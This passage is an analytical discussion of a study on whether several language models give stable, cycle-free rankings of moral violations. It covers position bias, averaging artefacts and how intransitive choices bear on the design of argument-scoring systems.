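Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are partial and unstable. But 60% is far more than chance would produce. Of the 2²¹ possible patterns of choices in a set, only 7! = 5,040 are free of cycles, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would pass the weak test about once in 416 sets. The random utility test is also so strict that it can reject choices that follow a single ranking almost perfectly. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 fail it because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 = 1.08, which is more than 1. Failures of the weak test are better evidence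 that there is no stable ranking.

Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. GPT-5.2 gave consistent results at three of the six severity levels, DeepSeek at one, and the other models at none. At one level, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. The swap reversed 18 of the 21 pairs in its ranking.

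A bias toward one position could explain some of the cycles even if the model's weights are stable. Suppose three violations have weights of 0.50 (A), 0.58 (B) and 0.65 (C), and the model adds 0.10 to whichever comes first. Given the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, it picks A over B (0.60 to 0.58), B over C (0.68 to 0.65) and C over A (0.65 to 0.60), which is a cycle even though the weights have a clear order. Conversely, if the pairs follow a fixed list of principles, a model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests whatever the content. Averaging the two presentation orders at each level of severity before testing for cycles would remove this bias and make the tests more informative.

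Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels. Four of the five models then passed the weak utility and random utility tests, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets, so Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact of averaging.

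Averaging can create a ranking from choices that have none. Suppose that at one level of severity, A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9, but C beats A with probability 0.6. At another level, B beats A and C beats B, each with probability 0.6, but A beats C with probability 0.9. Both patterns are cycles. Yet on average A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.65, which ranks A first, B second and C third.

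The averaged rankings may still reflect a real tendency. Four models from different developers agreed on the top and bottom of the ranking, which would be unlikely if the ranking were only a product of averaging. Severity might explain part of the agreement, because people rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations at every level. The study also leaves open whether newer models, or models that reason before answering, would make more orderly choices.

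These results matter most for argumentation systems when the scoring method hides cycles. A model that scores arguments one at a time can't produce a cycle within a run, because any three numbers can be ordered. Its scores therefore look like measurements of stable weights whether or not the model has any. Bradley–Terry fitting can also hide cycles, since it can assign strengths to comparisons that contain them.

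If there are no stable weights, averaging more scores produces a repeatable number, but that number depends on which prompts, orders and examples went into the average and doesn't estimate any underlying weight. A designer may still have good reasons to use it, but should then defend it as a policy, as they would a fixed priority between values.

Cycles can be legitimate, however, because the weight of a reason may depend on the alternative. Tucker gives an example with three options: rescuing a child from a fire and getting badly burned, standing by, or keeping a promise to meet a friend at a café. In Yu and colleagues' version, standing by is permissible compared with the rescue, and the rescue is permissible compared with the café, but standing by is not permissible compared with the café. Avoiding burns justifies not attempting the rescue, but it doesn't justify breaking the promise just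 to stand by.

Yu and colleagues show that such patterns can't arise if each option has the same reasons with the same weights in every comparison and all the reasons are of the same type, because the relation "makes impermissible" is then transitive. A designer who finds a cycle should therefore first check whether some reason really counts differently against different alternatives. A change in presentation order can't be such a reason. If the cycle remains after averaging both orders and nobody can explain it, the scores don't support a ranking of those options, and the system should leave the decision to a person.
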